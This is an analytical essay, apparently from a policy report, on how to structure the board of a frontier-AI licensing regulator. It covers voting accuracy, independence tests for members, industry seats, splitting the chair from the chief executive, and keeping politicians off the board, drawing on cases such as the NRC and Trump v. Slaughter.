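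The gain shrinks when members make the same mistakes. Suppose that two of the five learned to test models at the same developer and always reach the same view, which is still right 70 per cent of the time. When the pair is right, the board needs at least one correct vote from the other three, which it gets 97.3 per cent of the time. When the pair is wrong, all three others have to be right, which happens 34.3 per cent of the time. The board's accuracy is therefore 0.7 × 0.973 + 0.3 × 0.343 = 0.784, or 78 per cent. If three members share that background and always agree, they are a majority by themselves, and the board is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single member.

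The urn experiment seems to show a similar loss. Individual students were right 84.3 per cent of the time, so a majority of five would have been right about 97 per cent of the time if their mistakes had been unrelated. The groups were right 89.3 per cent of the time, probably because all five students watched the same balls and an unlucky run misled them all. Board members who all rely on one developer's test report are in much the same position.

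Voting can make a board less accurate than a single member. If a developer conceals a bad result so well that each member has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote of five members will be right 32 per cent of the time. Adding members does not help unless some have another source of information.

### How many seats an outsider needs

An outside party can control a board by persuading only some of its members. The number of votes it needs depends on the board's size, the quorum (the smallest number of members who can hold a valid vote) and the majority the law requires. The table assumes a quorum of just over half the board.

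| Board size | Votes to decide or block, if all vote and a simple majority wins | Votes to decide, if only a quorum attends | Votes to block, if a decision needs two-thirds of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

A two-thirds rule helps whoever benefits when the vote fails. It favours caution when the board votes on whether to approve a model, but favours the developer when the board votes on whether to withdraw one already in use.

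A stricter voting rule also rejects more safe models. In the earlier example with five independent members, a simple majority would wrongly approve an unsafe model 16 per cent of the time. Requiring four votes would cut this to 3 per cent, but the board would then approve only 53 per cent of safe models, down from 84 per cent.

A minority of members who vote for approval whatever the evidence can make a board much more likely to approve an unsafe model. If one of the five members votes this way, the chance rises from 16 to 35 per cent. With two such members it rises to 66 per cent, because they need only one of the other three to make an honest mistake. On a board of eleven, two such members would raise the chance from 8 to 27 per cent. A legislature that insists on industry seats should therefore put them on a larger board, even though a larger board is harder to assemble and makes it easier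 for each member to leave the reading to someone else.

### Who sits on the board

Executive members know the current cases, but they usually owe their jobs to the chief executive and will hesitate to vote against their boss. A non-executive majority can overrule the managers, but it learns about most problems from papers those managers write, so it needs a small budget for outside advice and the right to see original test results. Non-executives may also have other employers, and a member who also works for a ministry has a reason to keep that ministry happy. In 43 per cent of the boards that answered Hanretty and Koop's question, members could hold other public posts without asking permission, whereas only 6 per cent of agency heads could.

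A law can reserve seats for people with particular skills, and its wording affects who qualifies. If a seat requires experience of training frontier models, almost every candidate will have worked for a developer. If it requires experience of testing systems whose failure could kill people, engineers from aviation or nuclear power can apply too. Legislatures can also cap a profession's share, as Congress did when it limited accountants to two of the five seats on the board that oversees company auditors.

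Consumer or public seats are for people who bear the risks of the product and have no stake in its sales. Without staff of their own, these members will struggle to challenge technical claims, and a single member is easy to outvote. Industry seats go to people whom the regulated companies employ or choose. In Hanretty and Koop's survey, there were 102 agencies where someone nominated board members. In 17 of these, an unelected body from outside the agency made the nominations, and in most of those cases that body was the regulated industry. Across all types of nominator, almost a quarter of agencies said that nominations were binding. An industry can therefore have considerable influence over a board that has no formal industry seats.

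Some boards also admit a government observer, who can speak but not vote. The observer keeps the ministry informed about general policy. But when the board discusses one company's licence, the observer can tell members what the minister wants without giving an order, so the board should be able to exclude the observer from those discussions.

### Tests for an independent member

Hanretty and Koop found that 60 per cent of boards require their members to be independent. The word does little by itself, because a nominee who consulted for a developer last year can sincerely claim to be independent. A statute needs tests that an outsider can check. The American consumer safety statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, bars commissioners from working for companies that make or sell consumer products and from owning a substantial amount of their stock. An AI statute could go further:

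| Tie | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Employment | No job, directorship or paid advisory work for a frontier developer, its major investors or its lobby groups in the past three years |
| Shares and options | No shares, options or other assets whose value depends on a developer, except through broad investment funds |
| Research grants | No grants, free computing time or paid travel from a developer in the past three years, including support for the member's laboratory |
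| Family ties | No spouse, partner, parent, child or sibling who works for a developer or holds a large stake in one |
| Time since last payment | The three years start with the last payment or transfer of shares, even if the person resigned earlier |

The three-year period is only an example, but the starting date matters whatever the period. A researcher who resigns in January 2027 and receives her last shares in December 2028 would qualify in January 2030 if the period started with her resignation, but not until December 2031 if it started when she received those shares.

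Owners of shares in private companies often cannot sell when they want to, so a new member may be unable to obey an order to sell on appointment. A blind trust, in which a manager trades without telling the owner, does not help until the manager can sell, because until then the member knows what the trust contains. The statute would have to exclude owners of such shares or let them give the shares up.

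These tests do not detect friendships or shared assumptions, which Kwak considers important routes of influence. They also exclude many of the people who understand the technology best. A reasonable compromise is to apply the tests to the chair and a clear majority of members, and let one or two others have recent industry experience. As the voting example shows, those members should come from different companies.

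### Should the industry have a vote?

The best argument for industry seats is that regulators often know too little about the industry they oversee, as Japan's nuclear officials did before Fukushima. People who train frontier models know which tests are practical and which results are easy to fake. Supporters also expect companies to accept rules more readily if their own people helped to write them. Some self-regulatory bodies are built on this idea. One is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and has both industry and public members on its board.

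Opponents object that an industry member votes on rules that affect their employer's profits. Such a member could also see rivals' confidential test results, or support licence conditions that shut smaller rivals out. Because the industry has so few firms, giving one developer a seat could give it an advantage over the others.

The opponents have the better argument on voting, because a board can learn what a developer's engineer knows without letting the engineer vote. The point about acceptance is stronger for a voluntary body, which companies can leave, than for a licensing body, whose permission they need anyway.

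A board can get technical knowledge from a non-voting advisory panel. It would send draft rules to a panel of developers' engineers, academics and independent testers, publish the panel's advice and explain in writing when it rejected that advice. Publication lets other experts challenge arguments that developers might otherwise make only in private lobbying. Congress required it for the Atomic Energy Commission's panel in 1957. A panel can still have too much influence if the board has no staff to check its claims or if developers' employees fill most of the seats.

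The other common safeguard is recusal, where a member with an interest in a case takes no part in discussing or deciding it. The member should not receive the papers either, since they may contain a competitor's secrets. Recusal works reasonably well when the board is deciding whether to license one company's model, but badly when it is setting a general testing standard, because a member who owns shares in any developer has an interest in the outcome.

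Recusals also reduce the number of members who can vote. On a board of five with a quorum of three, two recusals leave three members, and two of them can decide the case. A third recusal prevents the board from deciding. A statute could name substitutes in advance, but they would have to pass the same tests. The statute should also let the remaining members rule on disputed recusals. Otherwise a developer could remove a strict member from its case by offering a grant to that member's old laboratory.

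## Separating the chair from the chief executive

Board members with no ties to developers still depend on whoever sets their agenda and writes their papers. If the chair is also the chief executive, one person does both. British regulators usually give the two jobs to different people. In the United States, President Jimmy Carter's 1980 reorganisation plan gave the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission executive powers because its five members had struggled to manage the agency together.

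### Who does what

Arrangements vary, but the table gives a typical division of the work and the risk of leaving it all to one person.

| Task | With separate posts | Risk if one person holds both |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | The chair, though other members can add items | An awkward case never reaches a meeting |
| Proposing a decision | The chief executive, who attaches the staff's own recommendation | Members see only the option that the head prefers |
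| Deciding | The board, by vote | The author of the proposal also runs the debate on it |
| Appraising and dismissing the chief executive | The non-executive members, led by the chair | The head leads the review of the head's own work |
| Speaking to ministers | The chair on policy and budgets, the chief executive on daily operations, and neither in private about a pending case | The head makes a private promise and then tells the staff to deliver it |

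By the time a licensing case reaches the board, the chief executive may have spent months negotiating with the developer and will want the deal to stand. A separate chair has less reason to defend it, but also knows less about it.

### From companies to public bodies

The idea of separating the two posts comes from company governance. In 1991, after several large British companies had collapsed, the London Stock Exchange, the accountancy profession and the Financial Reporting Council set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. Its *Cadbury Report* (1992) made the chair responsible for getting every relevant issue onto the agenda and ensuring that non-executive directors received timely information. A chair can only do this by standing back from the daily running of the business, so the committee thought the posts should "in principle" be separate.

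The committee did not require companies to separate the roles of chair and chief executive. One person could hold both if the board had a strong independent element, and directors could then take concerns about the combined post to a senior non-executive. Companies that departed from the committee's code had to give their reasons.

Some of the committee's smaller recommendations would be nearly as useful to a regulator as the split. It wanted boards to keep a written list of decisions that only they could take, and directors to be able to buy independent advice at the company's expense. It also wanted the whole board to decide on any removal of the company secretary, who administers its meetings and minutes. A regulator's board secretary who answered only to the chief executive would find it hard to insist that members see an awkward staff report.

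By 2007 almost 90 per cent of listed British companies had different people as chair and chief executive, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. In a 2008 survey of American companies, the figure was just over half. Regulators in the two countries differ in much the same way, since American commissions tend to put the chair in charge of the staff. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's main financial regulator, had one person in both posts until the Treasury split them in 2003.

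International guidance leaves governments free to choose whether to separate the two roles. The OECD's *The Governance of Regulators* (2014), a set of non-binding principles, distinguishes a governance board, which oversees the regulator and leaves most regulatory decisions to the chief executive, from a commission, whose members make most of those decisions themselves. A separate chair makes most sense on a governance board, because someone outside management needs to check management's work. The members of a full-time commission already do some of the managing, and it is difficult to decide how much more of it the chair should do than the others.

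The British statutes separate the posts but differ in who fills them:

| Regulator | Statute | Who appoints the chair | Who appoints the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended in 2012 | The Treasury | The Treasury |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Office of Communications Act 2002 | The Secretary of State | The board's non-executive members, with the Secretary of State's approval |
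| Office for Nuclear Regulation | Energy Act 2013 | The Secretary of State | The board, with the Secretary of State's approval |

These acts create the two posts without explaining why they are separate. The usual justification is the Cadbury Report's concern about concentrating power in one person. But the FCA's chair has to supervise a chief executive the Treasury chose. The boards of Ofcom and the nuclear regulator choose their own chief executives, although the minister's veto probably discourages them from picking anyone the government dislikes.

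### When a board has enough power to be worth having

A chair has little control over a chief executive who can safely ignore the board. John Uhrig, an Australian businessman, examined this problem in a review for his government. The review followed Prime Minister John Howard's promise in the 2001 election campaign to improve the governance of statutory authorities, especially those that affected business (Parliament of Australia, *The Uhrig Report and the proposed changes to EFIC*, 2004). Uhrig examined eight bodies, including the post office, the central bank and the competition, securities and banking regulators (Wettenhall, *Parliamentary Oversight of Statutory Authorities*, 2005). He submitted his report in June 2003, and the government released it 14 months later.

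Uhrig argued that a government should create a governing board only if it is willing to give the board full power to act, including the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A board without that power adds a layer between the minister and the chief executive and makes it harder to tell who is responsible. In such cases, Uhrig preferred to have no board and to have the executive head, or a small group of full-time commissioners, answer to the minister.

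After the insurer HIH collapsed in 2001, a royal commission recommended replacing the mostly part-time board of Australia's banking and insurance regulator with full-time executive members. The government did so in July 2003.

Uhrig's test is too strict for a safety regulator, though it is a good warning against boards without real power. A board that did not choose its chief executive can still refuse a licence if the statute gives it the vote. Uhrig's alternative also makes the regulator's head answer to a minister, a relationship that an independent regulator should weaken. A licensing board does not need full control of strategy, but it does need the final vote on major licences and some way to remove a chief executive who hides evidence from it.

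### The American nuclear regulator

Before 1980 the NRC's chair had no more authority than the other four commissioners. An NRC-funded study found that each commissioner dealt separately with office directors, who ran their own "independent fiefdoms". President Carter cited the study in his message to Congress (reproduced in U.S. Code, 1980). He also argued that the accident at Three Mile Island had shown that five people could not manage an emergency or speak to the public with one voice. The law did not let the commissioners delegate their emergency powers to one member.

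The Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator for the NRC, but Carter kept the five commissioners and strengthened the chair. Under *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, the commissioners decide policy, rules and individual cases. The chair is responsible for everything else, including most of the staff, spending within the budget that the commissioners approve, and emergencies at particular plants. The chair must delegate daily management to an executive director, who reports to the chair. The two posts are therefore separate, but the chair manages the executive director instead of acting as an outside check.

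In *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, GAO also favoured a stronger chair if Congress kept the commission. GAO thought the commissioners had failed to lead the staff, set measurable goals or define their own role.

The commission objected to Carter's first draft. Ahearne, then the chair, presented its objections to Congress in *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, although he disagreed with them. The commission argued that a chair with majority support could get things done without the new powers, and that a chair in the minority could use control of the staff to frustrate the other members. It expected that the chair would decide how much the other members knew about the agency's work. It also warned that the White House would gain influence in secret, because the president could appoint and remove the chair.

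Carter made some concessions in May 1980 in his *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan*. He added four senior posts, including the executive director, to those that needed the commissioners' approval, and required the chair to keep the commissioners "fully and currently informed". The commissioners can vote only on whether a disputed matter falls within policy, rules or individual cases, and did not get the power to take up whatever agency business they liked by majority vote.

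That limit mattered thirty years later, in October 2010, when the NRC's chair, Gregory Jaczko, told staff to stop work on their safety evaluation of a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy had applied to the NRC for permission to build the store, but the Obama administration had since decided to abandon the project. Jaczko presented his instruction as carrying out the budget, which was his job. Most of the commissioners disagreed with his instruction.

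*The NRC Inspector General Report on the NRC Chairman's Unilateral Decision* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012) records the hearing testimony of the agency's inspector general, Hubert Bell, on his investigation. After 39 interviews, Bell concluded that Jaczko had acted within his legal powers but had strategically given three of the other four commissioners varying amounts of information about his plans. One commissioner proposed a vote to keep the work going. Two others chose not to vote, so there was no majority to overrule the chair.

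In *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko*, Jaczko said the findings confirmed that he had followed the law. Henry Waxman, a Democrat on the committee, added that Congress had since voted money to close the review. Bell found no sign that the president had contacted Jaczko about it, although the decision matched the administration's policy.

The dispute went much as the commission had feared in 1980, though one case is not enough to show that the NRC's structure is bad. Carter had responded to those fears with a duty to keep members informed. That duty did not prevent the dispute, probably because the chair largely decides what counts as informing them. A right for every member to see any staff paper would be harder to get around.

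The case for putting one person in charge is stronger in an emergency. The chair of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission can then act alone but must give the commissioners a full report afterwards. A later law also requires the chair to notify them and four congressional committees within a day of starting to use the emergency powers. An AI regulator could let its chief executive order a temporary halt, subject to the same reporting duties, without also making that person the chair.

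### Evidence from companies

Researchers have studied the split between chair and chief executive far more often in companies than in public bodies. *Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) pooled 31 studies comparing companies with separate and combined posts, and found little evidence of a consistent link with financial performance. *CEO Duality* (Krause, Semadeni and Cannella, 2014) reviewed the later research and still found no general answer.

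An average near zero can result from gains in some companies offsetting losses in others. Krause and Semadeni (2013), in *Apprentice, Departure, and Demotion*, found signs that taking the chair away from a sitting chief executive tended to help companies that had been doing badly and hurt those that had been doing well.

Company studies of separating the chair from the chief executive do not transfer well to regulators. They mostly measure profits or share prices, which regulators do not have. A company board mainly guards against managers who serve themselves at the shareholders' expense, whereas a regulator's board also has to resist pressure from ministers and the companies it licenses. Companies also choose their own structure, often when they are already in trouble, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the split.

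Nobody appears to have compared regulators that separate the posts of chair and chief executive with those that combine them to see which make better decisions or resist more pressure. Separation does not guarantee good supervision. Britain's Financial Services Authority had separated the posts four years before the 2007 run on the bank Northern Rock, and its own auditors later found serious failings in its supervision of the bank. The argument for separation therefore depends on working through what each person could do in a difficult case.

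### A licensing case

Suppose a developer applies to release a model. The regulator's staff find that it can help an unskilled person break into company networks, and they recommend refusal. The chief executive expects the developer to sue and would rather settle, letting the model go on sale with extra monitoring and a promise to fix the problem within six months. Then the technology minister calls the chair to say that the developer would build its next data centre abroad if the regulator refused.

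A minister might call the chair about a settlement that the chief executive wants and the staff oppose. If one person holds both posts, that person also manages the staff and decides what the board will see. They can ask the staff to reconsider, present the settlement as the agency's own recommendation and put it at the end of a long agenda. None of this necessarily breaks a rule, and the other board members may never hear about the call.

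If the posts are separate, a minister who calls the chair about a settlement is talking to someone who cannot instruct the staff or sign it. The chair can ask for the minister's views in writing and tell the other board members about the call. The chief executive can still argue for the settlement, but the chair can make sure the board also sees the staff's recommendation. The board may still settle, and may be right to, but it will know what its staff found and who has been applying pressure.

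The benefit of separating the chair from the chief executive depends on what each can do alone. Suppose a minister wants to keep a case from the board and presses both of them, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of giving in (an invented figure). A single person in both posts would give in 30 per cent of the time. If either of two people can bring the full case to the board, the minister succeeds only when both give in, which happens 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if either can keep the case from the board, the minister needs only one to give in, and the chance rises to 51 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), which is worse than not separating the posts. The statute should therefore let the chair and the chief executive each put a case on the agenda, and let neither take one off.

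Ontario's energy regulator has gone further since 2020 by having a separate group of commissioners, led by a chief commissioner, decide cases. A chair and board of directors oversee the chief executive. A minister who called the chair about a licence would be speaking to someone with no vote on it. This structure requires a third senior post, which a small AI regulator may struggle to fill.

### Where separation fails

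The calculation depends on the chair knowing about the staff's objections. A chair who works two days a week may see only the chief executive's summary, which may describe the settlement at length and mention staff concerns only briefly near the end. Under the NRC's plan, any employee may go directly to a commissioner about a critical safety problem that is not receiving proper attention. An AI statute could copy this safeguard and also require that every member receive the staff's written recommendation unedited. The chair would still need one or two assistants whom the chief executive could not dismiss, since reading the evidence takes time.

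A chair with plenty of time can cause the opposite problem by trying to run the agency. Staff then receive two sets of instructions, and a developer who dislikes the chief executive's answer can appeal to the chair. Cadbury's committee wanted "a clearly accepted division of responsibilities" at the top of a company, and a regulator should publish its own. If the chair and chief executive still cannot work together, the other members need the power to replace one of them. Otherwise the quarrel will go to the minister, who can choose the more agreeable of the two.

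Separation also does little if the same minister picks both people for their loyalty. In the example, a chair and a chief executive who always reacted in the same way would give in 30 per cent of the time, as often as one person in both posts. The Treasury appoints both at the FCA, which creates this risk but does not prove that either is compliant. Spain's AI agency also separates the posts, but a state secretary in the government chairs it. Letting the board choose the chief executive without a ministerial veto would give the regulator at least one leader who does not owe the job to the minister. Even then, the minister may be able to replace an uncooperative chair, as British ministers did at the competition regulator in 2025.

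## Keeping elected officials off the board and answering to them

A minister who sits on a regulator's board can argue for a licence at a meeting and then vote on it, so legislatures often bar serving politicians from these boards. But legislatures also need some way to hold the boards to account, because their decisions affect people who had no part in choosing the members.

### How the law keeps politicians off

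The simplest rule bars serving legislators and ministers from appointment. The law also has to cover board members who later enter politics, and countries differ on whether they lose the board seat or the political office.

In Britain, the *House of Commons Disqualification Act 1975* bars members of certain public bodies from sitting in the House of Commons. These bodies include Ofcom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Competition and Markets Authority and, since January 2026, the Building Safety Regulator. Ministers may still appoint an MP to one of them, but the MP then loses their seat. If someone still on the board is elected to the Commons, the result is void. The Act does not stop board members from campaigning while they are still deciding cases, provided they resign before polling day, although a regulator's own code of conduct may forbid it.

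British disqualification law is meant more to limit the government's influence over Parliament than to keep politicians off regulators' boards. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Report On Disqualification Legislation* explains that the law is based on the principle that people appointed to paid posts by ministers or the Crown should not also sit in the legislature. At the time of that report, the bar usually applied only to posts paying at least £10,000 a year, and it covered many, but not all, large public bodies. The House of Commons Disqualification Act 1975 does not apply to the House of Lords. Michael Grade, a Conservative peer, became chair of Ofcom in 2022. He stopped sitting as a Conservative, but the Act did not require him to.

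Ireland's Communications Regulation Act 2002, which created the country's telecoms regulator, automatically removes a commissioner who is elected to either house of parliament or to the European Parliament. The same applies to a commissioner nominated to the Senate, some of whose members the prime minister chooses. This suits a regulator better than the British rule because nobody has to ask the politician to leave. A stricter clause would end membership when a person accepts nomination as a candidate, since a candidate already has voters and donors to please.

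The Incompatibility Clause in Article I of the US Constitution bars anyone who holds a federal office, in any agency, from serving in Congress at the same time. A companion clause bars legislators, during the term for which they were elected, from taking a civil office that Congress created or raised the pay for in that term. A senator who voted to create an AI commission therefore could not chair it until that term ended, even after resigning from the Senate.

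Bans on legislators holding other offices can be weakly enforced. In *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974), the US Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to members of Congress who held commissions in the military reserves, because the citizens who sued had suffered no injury of their own. In Britain, anyone who claims that an MP is disqualified can ask the Privy Council for a declaration, after giving up to £200 as security for costs. An AI statute should likewise specify who can bring a case.

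### Who still gets in

Most people with strong political ties do not hold elected office. The table lists rules a statute could use and the people each rule would not cover.

| Person | Possible rule | Who still qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Serving legislator or minister | Ineligible, and a board member who becomes one loses the board seat the same day | Someone who resigned last week |
| Candidate | Loses the board seat on accepting nomination | Someone still seeking a nomination |
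| Party officer | No paid or elected post in a party | An ordinary member or a large donor |
| Former minister or political adviser | A waiting period, for example three years | A close friend of the current minister |
| Donor | No political donation above a set sum in the past three years | Someone whose spouse or company made the donation |
| Serving civil servant | Must leave the civil service first | An official on leave who expects to return |

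A ban on serving legislators does little by itself to keep people with strong party ties off a board. In 2017, President Trump nominated Kevin McIntyre and Richard Glick to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas. Neither was a member of Congress, but *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)*, by Feinstein and Hemel, describes both men's party ties. McIntyre had given thousands of dollars to Republican candidates, while Glick was a long-standing Democratic donor and worked as general counsel to the Democrats on the Senate's energy committee.

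Serving civil servants may be the most awkward group, because a minister is in effect their employer. Britain's 1975 Act bars them from the Commons but not from a regulator's board. An official from the technology ministry could therefore vote on a licence the ministry wants, unless the regulator's own statute forbids it.

Waiting periods delay the appointment of former ministers and their advisers, who know how to write rules and withstand a hostile committee, and a new regulator will need people who can do both. Candidates could easily evade a ban on party membership by resigning from their party the day before appointment. It makes more sense to apply the waiting period to people who held ministerial or advisory posts, and to publish everyone else's party ties and donations.

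### Party allies on European boards

Politicians who cannot sit on a board can still fill it with allies. To find out how often they do, Ennser-Jedenastik traced the careers of about 700 people appointed between 1996 and 2013 to lead over 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries (*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, 2016). He counted people as tied to a party if they had held public or party office, stood as a candidate, worked as a politician's aide or joined the party. In a handful of cases, he relied on press reports that someone was close to a party.

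He compared these ties with an index of how well the law protected each agency's leaders. Long terms, protection against dismissal and a ban on holding political office all raised an agency's score. In the fifth of the sample with the least legal protection, 14 per cent of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35 per cent in the fifth with the most.

The pattern held after he adjusted for country, agency size and several other factors. For an otherwise typical appointee, the estimated chance of a tie to the government rose from 3 per cent at the bottom of the index to 26 per cent at the top. The share of appointees with such ties also varied widely by country, from half of Austria's 18 appointees to none in Denmark and Finland.

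Ennser-Jedenastik argues that politicians who cannot give an agency orders have more reason to appoint someone who already shares their aims. This fits his finding that the odds of a government tie were almost three times as high for chief executives as for other appointees. But governments may also give the most legal protection to the agencies that matter most to them, and those agencies would attract party loyalists anyway. The index combines several rules, so the study cannot isolate the effect of a ban on political office.

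The sample included medicines, food safety and environmental regulators, so the study is more useful for designing AI regulators than one covering only utilities. But it does not show whether party appointees make worse safety decisions. Ennser-Jedenastik acknowledges in *Political Appointments and Regulatory Outcomes* that, outside central banks and high courts, hardly anyone has systematically studied how partisan appointments affect policy.

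A party ally may become harder to control after taking office. *Between party politics and independence*, from the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), describes research for the fund which found that in agencies with little independence, heads with ties to the government kept their jobs longer than heads with ties to the opposition. In very independent agencies the difference almost disappeared. Legal protection therefore seems to do little to keep governments from choosing party allies, but it does make those allies safer in their jobs if they later disappoint the people who chose them.

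### Party-balance rules

In the United States, commissioners can belong to a political party, but the law often limits how many can come from the same one. On a typical five-member commission, the limit is three. Over half of the federal government's multi-member agencies have such a rule, according to *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018). Sceptics thought that presidents could evade the rule by choosing members of the other party who agreed with them, and a 1976 report for a Senate committee claimed that presidents of both parties had done so.

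Feinstein and Hemel tested the claim on 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014, using their personal campaign donations to estimate their political views. Appointees from the other party differed in their views from the president who chose them, and the rules had a much stronger effect from the mid-1990s. Carter often found moderate Republicans to appoint, and Reagan often found conservative Democrats, but by Clinton's presidency the parties had sorted by ideology and few such people remained. The gap did not depend on whether the president's opponents controlled the Senate, which suggests that the shortage of like-minded candidates mattered more than pressure from senators.

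On a politically mixed board, members from the minority party might warn the legislature about what the majority is doing and challenge assumptions that the other members share. Feinstein and Hemel don't claim that either happens, because they studied who sat on the boards, not how well the boards worked. Challenging shared assumptions would help an AI regulator only if members from different parties made different mistakes about an AI model.

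The limit can also help a new president. If one of five terms ends each year, a president who inherits five opponents has to wait for three vacancies to gain a majority. With a limit of three, the president inherits at most three opponents and needs only one of their seats to become vacant.

But the rule limits how many members one party may have without requiring the president to appoint anyone from the other, so a commission with three Republicans and two empty seats complies with a three-member limit. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, without giving a cause, as the ABA Journal reported. When a reporter asked whether he would appoint Democrats to independent commissions, his press secretary answered "No", according to The Washington Times (2025). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for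 Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The party limit itself may not survive either. The law firm Cooley, in *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies*, points out that the Court ruled on dismissing commissioners, not on who may be appointed. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the ruling still leaves party limits open to challenge. According to The National Law Review, the Court appears to have left the issue open deliberately.

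Other countries could write a stronger rule by letting opposition leaders nominate the minority members, or by requiring at least one minority member to be present for the board to meet. The attendance requirement would stop a government from leaving the minority seats empty, but it would also let minority members block a decision by staying away, which would be dangerous when the board needs to withdraw a model quickly.

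### Regulators whom voters elect

Some American states let voters elect the commissioners who set electricity prices. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, explain why this might change the commissioners' decisions. A governor who appoints the regulator also runs schools, roads and taxes. Few voters will reject a governor they otherwise like because of one appointee's decision on electricity prices, so the governor can please the power companies without losing many votes. Candidates for a separate regulatory post campaign only on regulation, which gives them a reason to side with consumers.

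Hauge writes in *Oust the Louse* that early studies found no consistent benefit to consumers from electing regulators, but considers Besley and Coate's later evidence convincing. Besley and Coate found that states with elected regulators had lower electricity prices, and that companies there passed on less of their cost increases. In a short review, Besley describes an earlier version of their study, which compared residential, commercial and industrial prices in 40 states, none of which changed how it selected regulators during the period studied. He also cites a study of 1985 data that found lower telephone rates in states with elected commissioners. Another study found that life insurers doing business in California lost market value when the state switched to electing its insurance commissioner.

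States did not choose their systems at random, so whatever led some of them to elect regulators may also explain part of the difference. The results also concern prices, which customers see on every bill, while they get no regular report of the risk from an AI model. An elected AI regulator might win more votes by approving popular products quickly than by preventing an accident that voters would never know about. Besley also mentions credit ratings that suggest elected regulators reduced utilities' profit margins, which is good for customers unless the utilities save money by cutting maintenance.

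Besley and Coate's argument also counts against giving legislators seats on the board. Voters choose a legislator based on dozens of issues, so they are unlikely to remove one over a vote to license a model. Elected members would expose the board's decisions to political pressure without giving voters much control over them.

### The democratic objection

Many people think that elected politicians should decide these matters anyway. Elected officials have challenged the legitimacy of central banks, regulators and courts in several countries and have sometimes tried to take powers back, as Thatcher (2022) describes in *Reversing delegation*. Applied to frontier AI, the objection has three premises:

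1. Deciding whether to allow a powerful model involves moral choices and national security, as well as technical facts. Someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable, who should bear it, and whether delay would help a rival country.
2. In a democracy, people whom voters can remove should make such choices.
3. Voters cannot remove the members of an independent board.

It follows that an independent board should not make these choices.

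The US Supreme Court accepted a constitutional version of this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", as the law firm Gibson Dunn reports in *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). His reasoning depends on where the US Constitution places executive power, so it does not bind other countries and may not persuade them. Even in the United States there is an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve, whose protection against removal without cause the Court upheld on the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

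The third premise is true, but voters keep some indirect control because a legislature can abolish the board or change its powers. The first premise combines two decisions that a statute can separate. Choosing how much risk the public should accept is a moral and political decision, while judging whether a particular model exceeds that level is mostly technical.

The separation between political and technical decisions is never complete. Suppose a legislature bans any model with more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of enabling an attack that kills a thousand people. The staff's best estimate for a new model is 1 in 200,000, but they cannot rule out 1 in 20,000. The board must then decide how much doubt to tolerate, which is partly a moral choice. The legislature can narrow that choice by requiring the developer to prove that the model is safe and by stating how strong the proof must be,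 but it cannot eliminate the choice while the tests remain this imprecise.

The objection has some force. It supports letting elected officials set the standard and, in rare cases, publicly overrule the board, but not giving a legislator a seat. A legislator would answer to one constituency and might later sit on the committee that reviews the decision.

### What a legislature may delegate

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in *Regulating Europe* (1996) and related work that a legislature may give an independent agency tasks that aim to make society as a whole better off, such as correcting a market failure. In his view, elected politicians should make the decisions that mainly take from one group to give to another. He thought an agency could earn legitimacy through a clear and limited mandate, expertise, published reasons and review by the courts.

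By that standard, preventing a catastrophic accident is suitable for delegation, but deciding how to compensate workers who lose their jobs to AI is not. Many decisions are less clear. Requiring a costly safety test, for example, reduces the danger for everyone but also shifts business from small developers to large ones.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out a more demanding list of conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018). The table simplifies the main ones and applies them to licensing frontier models.

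| Tucker's condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The legislature can state a clear goal | Partly. It can list the harms to prevent but will struggle to put a number on acceptable risk |
| The public's preferences are fairly stable | Probably for preventing mass deaths, less so for jobs or political content |
| Politicians cannot credibly commit themselves to the policy | Yes, because a minister will often have good reasons to waive a safety test |
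| The agency's tools are likely to work, and outside experts can judge them | Doubtful. The tests are new, and many of the experts work for developers |
| The agency does not make major choices about values or about who gains and loses | Only if the legislature makes those choices first |
| The legislature can oversee the agency | Only if it has technical staff of its own |

A regulator with a narrow duty to prevent large-scale loss of life comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but one told to make AI "safe, fair and beneficial" does not, because the legislature would be leaving the board to settle its hardest arguments. The doubt about whether the tools work is more serious, and is a reason to make the board's powers expire after, say, five years unless the legislature renews them. By then there should be more evidence about the tests.

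### Ways to hold the board to account

Governments can make a regulator both independent and accountable. The OECD scores regulators of energy, communications, transport and water on both, from 0 to 6, and finds that the more independent ones tend to have more accountability measures. Between 2018 and 2023, the average independence score barely changed, from 4.11 to 4.14, while the average accountability score rose from 4.29 to 4.44. These scores cover formal arrangements in economic regulation, and do not show whether hearings or published reports change decisions. Independence and accountability may also go together because well-governed countries adopt more safeguards of both kinds.

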